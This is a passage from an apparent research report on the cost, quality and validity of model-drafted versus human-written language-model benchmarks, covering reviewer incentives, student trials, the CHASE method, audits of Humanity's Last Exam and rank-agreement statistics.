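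The bound holds only if the auditor recognises every defect. If the auditor misses a fifth of them, the audit has effectively checked 40 of the 50 items, and the bound rises to 7.5%.

It also assumes a random sample. In *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, four doctoral students checked whether problems were clearly and completely stated, but did not check any answers. They earned $26 per review, and 5 of their reviews (3.6%) reported specific defects. The percentages imply 138 reviews, which would have cost about $3,600. Reviewing all 14,000 problems at that rate would cost roughly $364,000. If the 138 reviews had covered randomly chosen problems, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate would be about 7.5%. But the students picked problems they felt familiar with, and those may be clearer or better known than the rest.

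If 2.5% of CyberMetric's questions are defective, in line with the estimate by Tihanyi and colleagues, a random sample of 400 would contain about ten defective questions. The estimate from that sample would range from roughly 1% to 5%.

### Published prices and hours

Model fees are a very small part of the cost of a benchmark that specialists review. *YourBench* reports fees under $2 per domain. A day's questions for *OKBench* cost $4.21, including $1.73 for checking. Fees are higher for harder material. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports $514.76 for 1,854 tasks based on 84 textbook chapters. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, which took almost half of the money. *EternalMath* reports fees below $10 per finished mathematics problem, and people reviewed only a small subset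 of the problems.

For the financial questions in *FinInteract*, processing a source passage cost 3.5 cents on average. Only 11.3% of passages produced an accepted item, so the cost formula gives $0.035 / 0.113 = $0.31 per accepted item. Almost all the rejected passages were dropped early, because most passages contained no real ambiguity to ask about. Specialist review of every passage at $5 each would have added about $44 to the cost of each accepted item, which is a good reason to run the automatic filters before the human review.

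For hybrid benchmarks, the most useful figures are the hours reviewers spent. Legal experts were paid about $75 for revising 20 items and evaluating 60 in *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark drafted with GPT-4o. The developers estimated this at 2.5 hours of work, or less than two minutes per item. That seems very little time to check a question that draws on several legal provisions. In *RPC-Bench* (2026), models turned peer-review comments and the replies to them into questions about research papers. People with at least a master's degree then spent five to six minutes on each question, with a limit of 80 a day.

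Expert-written sets cost far more. *ELAIPBench* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cost about 50,000 yuan (around $7,000) for 403 multiple-choice questions about artificial-intelligence papers. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cost about $100,000 for 899 questions from 261 fields, which graduate students and industry specialists wrote and reviewed.

| Benchmark | How the items came about | Published figure | Per released or reviewed item |
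|---|---|---|---|
| *OKBench* | Automatic | $4.21 for 2,350 items, model fees | 0.2 cents |
| *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* | Automatic | $514.76 for 1,854 tasks, model fees | 28 cents |
| *FinInteract* | Automatic, with human spot checks | Model fees only | 31 cents |
| *KoBLEX* | Hybrid | About $75 for 80 items, expert pay | 94 cents, under 2 minutes |
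| *RPC-Bench* | Hybrid | Time only | 5–6 minutes |
| Dai and colleagues | Expert-written | About 50,000 yuan for 403 items, writing and checking | About $17 |
| Jin and colleagues | Expert-written | About $100,000 for 899 items, whole project | About $111 |

The prices in this table are hard to compare because wages differ widely. For *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for text and image search, annotators spent 10 minutes on each question and validators another 4. At $7 an hour, that comes to $1.63. At the roughly $95 an hour that experts received for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same 14 minutes would cost $22. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), 1,242 answers from online workers cost $1,744, or about $1.40 each.

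Hybrid drafting saves money if reviewing is much faster than writing. Suppose one specialist takes 30 minutes to write an item and another takes 5 minutes to check it, both at $60 an hour. An item written by a specialist costs $35, including the check. A model's draft costs $5.10 to produce and check, so the hybrid method is cheaper if more than 15% of drafts pass. If checking takes 20 minutes because the source is a long report, the costs rise to $50 and $20.10, and at least 40% of drafts have to pass. *XL-DocBench*, whose documents average 297 pages, released 43% of its drafts, although automatic filters removed some of the others more cheaply than expert review would have.

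This comparison understates the work of writing questions because it assumes that every written item is usable. In the project by Dai and colleagues, 67% of the expert-written questions initially failed an automatic check because at least one of three models could answer them, and 38% initially failed a check on whether the quoted evidence supported the answer. The writers had to revise these questions, so many expert drafts need more work too.

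### Paying reviewers for care

Reviewers paid a fixed amount per item have a financial reason to work fast, and approving an item is usually faster than finding a fault in it. Jin and colleagues argue that this leads to "lazy consensus", in which reviewers approve whatever looks acceptable. Their main example is *Humanity's Last Exam*, which capped checking at about five minutes per question. They cite a later audit in which 29% of the biology and chemistry items conflicted with published research. Difficult material and rewards for questions that models answered incorrectly may also have contributed to that rate.

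Their alternative is a contest in which two reviewers assess each item independently. Both receive a base wage, and the one whose review scores higher also receives a bonus if that score reaches a minimum. Without the minimum, two reviewers could agree to do little work and share the bonuses. The organisers also audit a random 5–10% of approved items and penalise both reviewers of any item they find to be flawed.

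Whether the bonus works depends on how much it rewards extra effort. Let ΔC be the cost to the reviewer of working carefully, and Δp the amount by which careful work raises the chance of winning. With fixed pay, careful work costs ΔC and earns nothing extra. In the contest it earns B × Δp on average, so a reviewer gains from it whenever this exceeds ΔC. Because Δp depends on how hard the other reviewer works, Jin and colleagues use its lowest value:

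B > ΔC / Δp_min

If careful work takes ten extra minutes, worth $10, and raises the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points, the bonus must exceed $40. If noisy scoring reduces that gain to 10 points, the bonus must exceed $100. One of the two reviewers wins the bonus whenever the minimum is reached, so the bonus can add almost its full value to the review cost of every draft.

The proof assumes that more effort produces better reviews, that the organisers' score rises with the quality of the review apart from random noise, and that the two reviewers' results are independent. The same assumption of independence made the second reviewer look so effective, and it fails here too when a persuasive wrong answer misleads both reviewers. A bonus also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack, such as the existence of the bulletin that changed the turbine's waiting time.

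The theory behind the bonus requires a score for the quality of the review, but the procedure as described uses the sum of the item's ratings, such as those for factual accuracy and logical rigour. Jin and colleagues do not explain who validates these ratings. If the reviewers' own ratings counted, the bonus would go to the more generous reviewer.

Jin and colleagues compare a pilot phase of about 1,000 submissions under fixed pay with a later phase under the contest. The share of items that reviewers sent back or rejected rose from 41% to 58%, and the share of approved items that failed an audit fell from 8.7% to 3.4%. The audit failure rate is more relevant because it estimates how many errors remain after review, while a higher rejection rate could also mean worse submissions. But the pilot's 8.7% may rest on very few items. Reviewers approved about 590 of the pilot submissions, and if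 auditors checked 5–10% of those, only three to five items failed. The pilot is also described as having no audits, so it is unclear where the figure came from. Jin and colleagues call the numbers preliminary and acknowledge that the two phases may have differed in other ways. People wrote all the questions, so the scheme still needs a test on model-drafted items, where reviewers would all see the same draft and might be biased by it in the same way.

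Bonuses can also reward question writers for wrong answer keys. Dai and colleagues paid writers an extra 60 yuan if the answer from a verifier with the full paper didn't match the key, 30 if it matched but took more than 20 minutes, and nothing if it matched within that time. If the key was wrong, a verifier who answered correctly would earn the writer the top bonus. As a safeguard, another person first had to reach the keyed answer from excerpts the writer had chosen, but that person wouldn't see a passage elsewhere in the paper that contradicted the key.

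Verifiers answered 209 of the 403 questions incorrectly, and the benchmark classifies these as hard. None of the 21 model set-ups tested got more than two of them right on average. Random guessing should get about 14 right, even if any combination of the four options could be the answer. Very tempting wrong options or faulty answer keys could explain this result, and having experts recheck the 209 questions would show which.

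## Comparisons with questions written by people

The most direct way to see what a benchmark loses when a model drafts it is to have a model recreate a human-written benchmark, using similar passages and the same specification, and compare the two. Gill and colleagues did this with two reading-comprehension benchmarks based on Wikipedia. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic with the facts in a passage.

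### Rebuilding CondaQA and DROP

OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo drafted the new questions. The researchers first gave it prompts based on the original crowdworkers' instructions, but few of the resulting questions were valid. They then wrote prompts from scratch, and one researcher checked 16 questions for each promising version. Early versions produced valid questions only 37.5% of the time for CondaQA and 25% for DROP. To raise these rates, the researchers had the model write eight questions for each passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters, each a separate model call.

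With the final prompts, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions (from a sample of 114 passages) and 88.7% of the DROP questions (from 100 passages) were valid. The DROP prompt had scored 100% on a sample of 16, so a perfect score on a sample that small is weak evidence. The prompts were also hard to reuse. Listing the types of reasoning a question could require helped with DROP, but a similar list for CondaQA sharply lowered validity.

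Both datasets also contain edited versions of their questions or passages, which test whether a model has understood the text. In one CondaQA passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car. In the edited version, he loses the guitar too, which changes the answer to whether he could still use it. GPT-4-turbo also wrote such edits. It was good at rephrasing or removing a negation, but less reliable at changing what the negation applied to.

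### What the reviewers preferred

Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students compared generated questions with human-written ones. They did not know which was which, and chose the one that better met the dataset's specification. They judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%.

Reviewers seem to have seen little difference in quality between the model's questions and those written by people, although Gill and colleagues conclude that reviewers often preferred the model's work. The published percentages work out to 11 preferences for the model's questions and 10 for the human ones on CondaQA, and 8 against 6 on DROP, with ties on the rest. For edits that added a reasoning step to a DROP question, reviewers preferred the human versions 11 to 6. Counting only the generated questions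 that both an author and the reviewer had judged valid widens the model's lead to 8–3 and 7–1, but this removes the model's bad questions and leaves the bad human ones in.

### Higher scores on the generated questions

To compare difficulty, the researchers paid online workers to answer generated questions that one of the researchers had judged valid. They kept a question if at least two of three workers agreed on the answer. Five models then answered the questions in both the generated and the human-written versions.

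The DROP scores in the table are token F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference answer. The last two columns show how often a model answered a CondaQA question correctly for all four versions of its passage.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | All four versions, human | All four versions, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
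| GPT-4-turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Most scores were higher on the generated versions. The main exception was Llama, whose accuracy on single CondaQA questions was about the same on both versions but much lower on the generated set when it had to answer correctly for all four passages in a group. The generated set had only 44 groups, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

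The large gap on DROP is misleading. The human-written sample contained only questions that other researchers had later extended with an extra reasoning step, and these were unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the original DROP test set, it scored 83.1, less than two points below its score on the generated questions. The people who wrote DROP's questions also had to produce ones that an older question-answering system could not answer. Gill and colleagues deliberately left this requirement out of GPT-4-turbo's instructions, so even a real gap would partly reflect the different instructions.

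CondaQA is better evidence, because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the human-written sample as on the full set. GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 14 and 11 points higher on the generated questions, and the other three models scored 0 to 6 points higher. With 59 generated questions, a score of around 80% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The results suggest that valid generated questions can be easier than human-written ones, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

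The researchers note that they studied only two datasets and one generating model, the leading one when they began. They also suspect that their step-by-step prompts may have made the questions both more valid and easier. Their passages are short and need no specialist knowledge. Questions drafted from a technical manual might be harder than those drafted from a Wikipedia paragraph, although the very high scores on TSNBench show that specialised sources don't guarantee hard questions.

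### What reviewers cannot see

Exam researchers describe a question with two numbers that come from test-takers' answers. The difficulty index is the share who answer correctly, so a higher value means an easier question:

P = (number of correct answers) / (number of test-takers)

The discrimination index measures how well the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. It compares those with high and low scores on the whole test:

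D = (share of the high group answering correctly) − (share of the low group answering correctly)

If 90% of the best technicians and 50% of the weakest know the turbine's waiting time, D is 0.40. A value near zero means the question barely separates people who know the subject from those who don't. A negative value often indicates a wrong answer key. If the key gave 15 minutes, technicians who had read the current manual would lose the mark, while those who remembered the 2019 edition would gain it.

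Some studies use the point-biserial correlation instead:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(P(1 − P))

Here M₁ is the average test score of people who got the question right, M₀ is the average for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the test scores.

Very easy questions cannot discriminate well. If 95% of people answer correctly and the groups are the top and bottom halves, the discrimination index D can be at most 0.10, which happens when everyone in the top half and 90% of the bottom half answer correctly. But a reviewer who reads such a question sees only a clear sentence, a correct key and close adherence to the specification. Gill and colleagues explain their reviewers' choices in a similar way. The generated edits were simpler and followed the definitions closely, while human writers interpreted the definitions more freely and sometimes added flourishes, which looked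 like small faults when the edits were compared side by side.

The five models' scores only partly support the idea that the generated questions are worse at separating strong models from weak ones. On single DROP questions, the best and worst models were 24 points apart on the human-written set and 16 on the generated set. When a model also had to answer the edited version of each question correctly, the gap was 38 points on the human-written set and 46 on the generated set.

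Other ratings show that how good a question seems is only weakly related to its difficulty. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators rated screened ChatGPT questions slightly higher for cognitive level than questions written by educators, and correctly identified whether ChatGPT or an educator had written a question only 51.4% of the time. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, An (2026) had two models each draft about 1,000 mathematics questions from textbook passages to match official questions for the SAT, the American college admission test. Two model judges rated the new questions at least as high, on average, as the official ones. However, the sets were equivalent on only 9 to 12 of 24 criteria, and differed mainly in the depth of skill required and how well the difficulty matched its label. No students answered the questions, so the ratings cannot show which set better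 separates stronger students from weaker ones.

### Trials with real students

Medical schools have been testing model-drafted questions on students. Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, reviewed 15 studies published up to November 2024. Only five compared a model's questions with ones written by people. In the studies that measured difficulty for both, ChatGPT 3.5's questions were about 6 percentage points easier on average, but the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points harder to 20 points easier. Their discrimination index was 0.07 lower, but the true difference could be anywhere from 0.34 lower to 0.20 higher. The reviewers rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low.

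Newer trials are larger, but still use only a few dozen questions. In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) gave 82 medical students and 46 physicians in Cologne a practice exam on medical imaging and radiation therapy. It contained 24 questions by GPT-4o and 24 by experts on the same topics. Experts screened the model's questions for factual errors. For two topics, they rejected both of the model's first attempts and used it to generate new ones. The difficulty index was 0.67 for the model's questions and 0.65 for the experts', and the discrimination measure was 0.29 and 0.27, respectively. Test-takers did no better than chance at telling the model's questions from the experts'.

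The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two sets of questions are equal in quality. Judging by the spread across questions, the model's questions could be anywhere from about 10 percentage points harder to 15 points easier than those written by people. The result for discrimination is more precise, and these model-written questions are unlikely to be worse on that measure by more than about 0.06.

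Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, got a less favourable result. They asked the free version of Microsoft Copilot for questions on common childhood illnesses, using a very short prompt and no reference material. An examiner picked 25 of the 120 drafts for accuracy, relevance and breadth, and a paediatrician checked them. Another 25 questions came from a paediatrician. Among 159 students, the discrimination index was 0.19 for Copilot's questions and 0.29 for the paediatrician's. Three of Copilot's questions had negative values. Almost half of Copilot's wrong options were each chosen by fewer than 5% of students, compared with about a third of the paediatrician's. The paper's text and tables differ on several figures, including how many questions discriminated acceptably.

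The results may differ because of how much the experts intervened. In the Cologne trial, they screened and edited the model's output. Knight and colleagues wanted to test the tool with little human input, so they changed only spelling, grammar and the order of the options. But the trials also used different models and subjects, and the human-written questions in Knight's trial came from a single source without peer review.

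The trial most like the method in this report took place at Saarland University, where Vogt, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Can students identify AI?*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the materials of a family-medicine course. The models drafted 44 questions, and a panel of teachers and medical education experts accepted 36, with minor edits. Thirty of these went into a graded exam for 119 students, alongside 30 from the German national licensing exam. The model-drafted questions looked harder, with a median difficulty index of 0.76 against 0.93 (lower means harder). The overall difference was not statistically significant, but a follow-up analysis found Gemini's questions significantly harder than the licensing questions. Vogt and colleagues did not compare discrimination, so the extra difficulty could come from demanding questions or confusing ones.

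| Trial | Difficulty index, model | Difficulty index, human | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linde and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Knight and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Vogt and colleagues (medians) | 0.76 | 0.93 | – | – |

Other studies found smaller differences. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* reports difficulty indices of 0.70 for the model's questions and 0.64 for those written by people, and discrimination of 0.24 and 0.28 respectively. Neither difference was significant. In a physiology test with 42 students, *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* reports a reliability of 0.57 for 25 model questions and 0.67 for 25 human ones, so the human set gave more consistent scores. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating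 Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* reports no significant difference between faculty questions and those from a model trained on anesthesiology material, but neither set reliably separated strong students from weak ones.

Together, the trials suggest that reviewed model questions can come close to human ones, though they tend to be slightly easier and to separate strong students from weak ones slightly less well. The trials tested students, but a benchmark has to separate language models. A question about a drug's usual dose may divide a class of students while every current model answers it correctly.

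Vogt and colleagues also found that students were much more likely to say a question matched the curriculum if it was easy (correlation 0.76). Specialists may be less prone to this than students who have just struggled with a question, but the finding is another reason to test questions on people before judging their difficulty.

### Making questions harder on purpose

Builders can try to design difficulty into generated questions that would otherwise be too easy. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, present CHASE, a method that does this without human writers. CHASE starts with a simple question and its answer, then hides parts of the answer in a larger context. It therefore isn't limited to problems the model can solve, as it would be if the model invented a complicated problem and then solved it.

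For questions about documents, the steps are as follows, with the wind turbine as an illustration:

1. GPT-4o invents a person looking for information, such as a new technician with a collection of safety manuals.
2. It writes a question and an answer with several points: wait 20 minutes, check the gauge and lock the rotor.
3. It assigns these points to different documents.
4. It writes similar questions whose answers would be wrong here, such as the rules for an older turbine.
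5. GPT-4o-mini checks that none of this misleading material belongs in the real answer.
6. GPT-4o writes all the documents, and GPT-4o-mini checks that they contain every point of the answer and no additional relevant ones.

Each check is much easier than answering the final question, so a smaller model can do it. On average, a finished question has 3.6 answer points spread over 3.3 relevant documents, alongside 7.7 irrelevant ones. Patel and colleagues used similar ideas for programming tasks, and for arithmetic problems in which the answer to one step becomes an unstated fact in the next.

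GPT-4o scored 55% on the document questions it had helped to create, and the best of 15 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 63%. The researchers checked 100 items from each benchmark by hand and found 6 errors in the document questions, 3 in the programming tasks and 7 in the arithmetic problems. Wrong answer keys can therefore explain only a small part of the models' failures.

Some of the difficulty came from filtering out easier questions. The researchers removed half of the document questions that GPT-4o-mini had answered correctly twice, which reduced the set from 1,000 to 671. If this filter removed all 329, GPT-4o-mini had answered about 658 of the original 1,000 correctly on both attempts, but it scored only 50% on the final set. For arithmetic, the researchers removed roughly 75% of the problems it could solve, and the set shrank from about 1,500 to 500, so it must have been able to solve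 most of the original problems.

Composing questions, as CHASE does, made them harder than asking models directly for challenging ones. Patel and colleagues tested both methods and removed the same proportion of easy questions from each. GPT-4o scored 78% on the directly requested document questions and 89% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 55% and 60% on the CHASE versions. The direct method was also less accurate, with errors in 34 of 100 arithmetic problems.

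The scoring rules also added some difficulty. An answer to a document question counted as correct only if it included every required point and nothing irrelevant. When the researchers stopped penalising irrelevant material, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 49%, while GPT-4o's rose by only three percentage points.

CHASE answers part of the objection that Gill and colleagues raise by showing that a model can help produce questions that are mostly correct and hard for that same model. But there is no human-written set with the same specification, so nobody can tell whether the questions are as demanding as those a careful person would write. Patel and colleagues' closest comparison is with two other long-document benchmarks, on which the best models scored 53% and 54%, but those benchmarks use different texts and questions.

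CHASE is also hard to apply to existing documents. It can check that an answer is complete because a model writes all the documents to order. A real turbine manual may have another safety rule in an appendix, and a benchmark builder who missed it would mark an answer that included it as wrong. Spreading an answer over several documents also mainly tests whether a model can find and combine information. A specialist might write a short question that is hard because it depends on a subtle distinction, and CHASE has no step for finding such distinctions or deciding whether they matter in the specialist's work.

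### How clean are expert-written questions?

Errors in model-drafted benchmarks look less alarming when compared with those in expert-written ones. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and kept only 668 (27%) unchanged.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the published explanation. Several models also attempted each question up to eight times, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the answer key. In-house experts then used this evidence to decide whether to keep the item unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to flawed items, and in-house experts chose or combined them. They tried to preserve what each question was meant to test.

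The second stage produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 were set apart as uncertain because the reviewers could not settle whether they were valid. Many of these may still be valid, since they were in fields the repair stage did not cover, such as engineering and the humanities.

Some of the revised items had only a faulty explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many had a changed question or answer. After the revision, Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 percentage points on the full benchmark and 29.9 points on the items with a changed question or answer. If the full gain came from those items, they make up 7.8 / 29.9, or about 26%, of the benchmark. The figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 give the same result. About a quarter of the items may therefore have had a defect that could affect scoring, and some of the uncertain items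 could have one too.

Wrong answers made up most of the defects in answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Defects in the questions varied more by field. The most common was ambiguity in physics and, in computer science, damaged notation that changed the meaning. Some corrections are debatable. One question concerns a technique in which one model proposes words and another accepts or rejects them. It asks how often the second accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than always", because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. The revisers changed it to "always", which is right in theory. An engineer could defend the original answer, so the question may need more detail.

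All seven models with published results gained between 8 and 12 points on the revised benchmark. This suggests that many of their apparent mistakes had been correct answers to faulty items. But some of the gain could come from the revision process, because models supplied answers and proposed repairs. Experts who saw those answers may have leaned towards them, which would be consistent with the labelling experiments on anchoring. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the tested models, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was in line with the others.

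*Humanity's Last Exam* is also an extreme case. Its organisers selected questions that leading models got wrong, which favours questions with wrong answer keys, just as the difficulty filters described earlier do. Ordinary expert-written questions probably have fewer errors, but they still need careful checks.

### Writing flaws and outside audits

Questions written by people vary widely in quality. Balepur and colleagues had language models check items from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exams, such as having only one right answer and making every wrong option plausible. Questions from real student exams broke far fewer rules than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. The researchers estimate that in seven of the twelve benchmarks, over 90% of items broke at least two rules, which educators consider unacceptable.

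Among the sets that did not come from student exams, SuperGPQA, whose graduate-level questions were written by experts and language models together, had the fewest writing flaws. This is encouraging for human review of model drafts, but the audit checked the form of the questions and did not verify their answer keys against sources. It also left out the advice to avoid trivial material as too subjective, so it would not flag the turbine question about which edition the manual replaces.

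The best single model judge agreed with human raters on writing flaws with a kappa of only 0.53. Still, models scored lower on flawed items, by eight points across all twelve benchmarks and by more on SuperGPQA, where they averaged 45% on items that broke two or more rules and 57% on the rest. Poor wording may have confused the models, but difficult subjects may also lead to longer and more awkward questions.

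The options alone can also reveal the answer. If a question about turbines has the options "20 minutes", "wear gloves", "close the gate" and "call the office", a model could pick "20 minutes" as the odd one out without knowing anything about turbines. Balepur and colleagues found such shortcuts in 23% of items in SocialIQA, a crowdsourced set about everyday social situations, after excluding cases where a model had inferred the question.

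Repairing questions can add flaws. The extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro raised the estimated share of items with an implausible option from 7% to 17%. One item is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key gives "zero", but a model had added "does not change", which means the same thing, as a wrong option. When the researchers asked three recent models to fix the writing flaws in TruthfulQA, the share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items gained a new flaw. A builder who lets a model repair a rejected draft should therefore have someone review it again.

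These checks of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro are useful outside audits of benchmarks that combine human and model work, but neither benchmark consists of questions drafted from source documents and then reviewed by specialists. For TSNBench, CyberMetric and *XL-DocBench*, the quality figures cited here come from the benchmarks' own builders. An audit like the one by Zhai and colleagues could take much less work for these benchmarks, because auditors could check each answer against its source passage. A practical first step would be to have independent specialists answer a random sample of the questions without seeing the existing answers.

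## Whether these benchmarks rank systems as human-made ones do

A benchmark whose questions are too easy can still help someone choose between systems if it ranks them correctly. Nobody has an independent record of the correct ranking, so builders usually run the same models on an established, human-made benchmark and compare the two rankings. If the rankings nearly match, builders take this rank agreement as evidence that both benchmarks measure the same ability. *Benchmark^2* (2026), a set of methods for judging benchmarks, uses this reasoning and treats an average Kendall coefficient (explained below) above 0.7 as high consistency and one below 0.4 as low.

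Comparing how the two kinds of benchmark rank systems is popular partly because it takes computing time but no experts. The rankings don't always match. When Gill and colleagues rebuilt CondaQA, Llama 3.3 70B fell from first to last of five models on groups of four related questions.

### Two measures of rank agreement

Kendall's coefficient looks at the systems two at a time. A pair agrees if both benchmarks put the same system ahead. With n systems and no ties,

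τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a human-written benchmark ranks four systems in the order A, B, C, D, and a generated one ranks them A, C, B, D. The two benchmarks order five of the six pairs the same way and differ only on B and C, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Spearman's coefficient uses d, the number of places each system moves between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

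Here B and C each move one place, so Σd² is 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. Kendall's τ for the same rankings is 0.67, although both coefficients equal 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

A high rank correlation also means little when few systems are compared. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those differ from the human-made benchmark's ranking by at most one swapped pair, so a random ranking would reach a Kendall correlation of 0.67 or more one time in six.

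### Copies of MMLU and MMLU-Pro

*YourBench* tests its program by recreating seven subjects from MMLU. The program generated new questions from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, for under $2 a subject. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 1.00 with the original benchmark, which means that both ranked the models in the same order.

That result is for each model's average score across the subjects. Averaging evens out chance differences, so the models may have ranked in a different order in any single subject. A company testing models on its own field would have only one subject, so it couldn't count on the same agreement.

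The developers later copied the harder MMLU-Pro and tested 86 models, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. Scores on the copy had Pearson correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the original scores. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. With models that differ this much in size, almost any sensible test of knowledge would produce a high correlation, so the result doesn't show how well the copy ranks two models of similar ability.

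Another copy of MMLU-Pro agreed less closely with the original. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) chose an open textbook for each of six subjects and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b draft questions from it. The Spearman correlation across 13 models was 0.83, which is still fairly high given that the textbooks and the original questions covered different topics. They also checked 120 of the generated questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had a correct answer, an error rate of about 7.5%.

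### How much the generating model matters

In their main experiment, Majurski and Matuszek took 100 source passages from each of twelve existing question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. A generating model listed the topics in a passage and wrote a question about each. They repeated this with 13 generating models and compared the resulting rankings of systems with those from the datasets' original questions. They also pooled the questions from five of these models.

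| Generating model | Spearman, multiple choice | Spearman, open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Five models pooled | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

With 13 models in the ranking, a rank correlation of 0.91 corresponds to a typical shift of 1.6 places, and 0.61 to a shift of 3.3. The researchers say that their findings hold for both formats, but the drop in correlation is large. A language model had to grade the open-ended answers, and its errors may explain some of the drop.

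The model that was best at generating questions was not the most capable one, so someone building a benchmark could not have picked it from a leaderboard. Pooling several models is safer than relying on one, though Gemma 3 27B alone did much better than the pool on open-ended questions.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that its long, detailed questions helped the models too much. Such a test is useless for most purposes, but its ranking of the models still had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking from the human-made test.

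Many of the human-written questions in this study referred to a passage that the models under test would not see, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them and added wrong options where necessary. Llama 4 Maverick was also the generating model with the highest multiple-choice agreement, perhaps because the human and generated sets shared its style. The researchers tried two other models for the rewording and report that this barely changed the results.

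### Choosing a search method or an answering model

Many companies want a benchmark for a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Such a system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, then gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Its developers have to choose both the search settings and the language model.

In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether generated questions are a good guide to each choice. They used two public datasets based on Wikipedia and two document collections from the software company Pegasystems, where employees or customers had asked an assistant questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each collection, which the researchers compared with 94 to 100 human questions.

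To compare search settings, the researchers ranked four versions of the same system. The first retrieved a single passage, the second up to five, and the third up to ten. The fourth always retrieved ten, however weak the match. The rankings from the model-drafted and human-made benchmarks mostly agreed. When answers were scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer, Kendall's coefficient averaged 0.84 across the four collections. The average would be about the same if one pair of systems swapped places in two of the collections and the rankings matched exactly in the other two. With two other measures of similarity to the reference answer, the coefficient averaged 0.67.

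These rankings were fairly easy to reproduce, because retrieving more passages usually helped on both kinds of question. The exception was context precision, which measures whether the relevant passages come first in the search results, and for which the coefficient averaged only 0.08. All four versions scored well on the generated questions, since the top passage usually contained the whole answer, but the version with a single passage did clearly worse on most of the human sets. A developer who relied on the generated questions and this measure would have missed that real questions often need more than one passage.

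Agreement was much lower when van Elburg and colleagues kept the search fixed and compared five answering models. It varied widely between collections and scoring methods, and some coefficients were negative. The researchers suggest that differences in the models' writing styles affect how closely their answers match the reference. GPT-4o was also among the five models, so self-bias could have changed its rank. With only five systems and about 100 questions per set, chance probably contributed too.

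A company expert built the answer keys for the two company datasets by editing the existing assistant's answers, so these keys may favour systems that phrase things as the assistant did.

### What students actually asked

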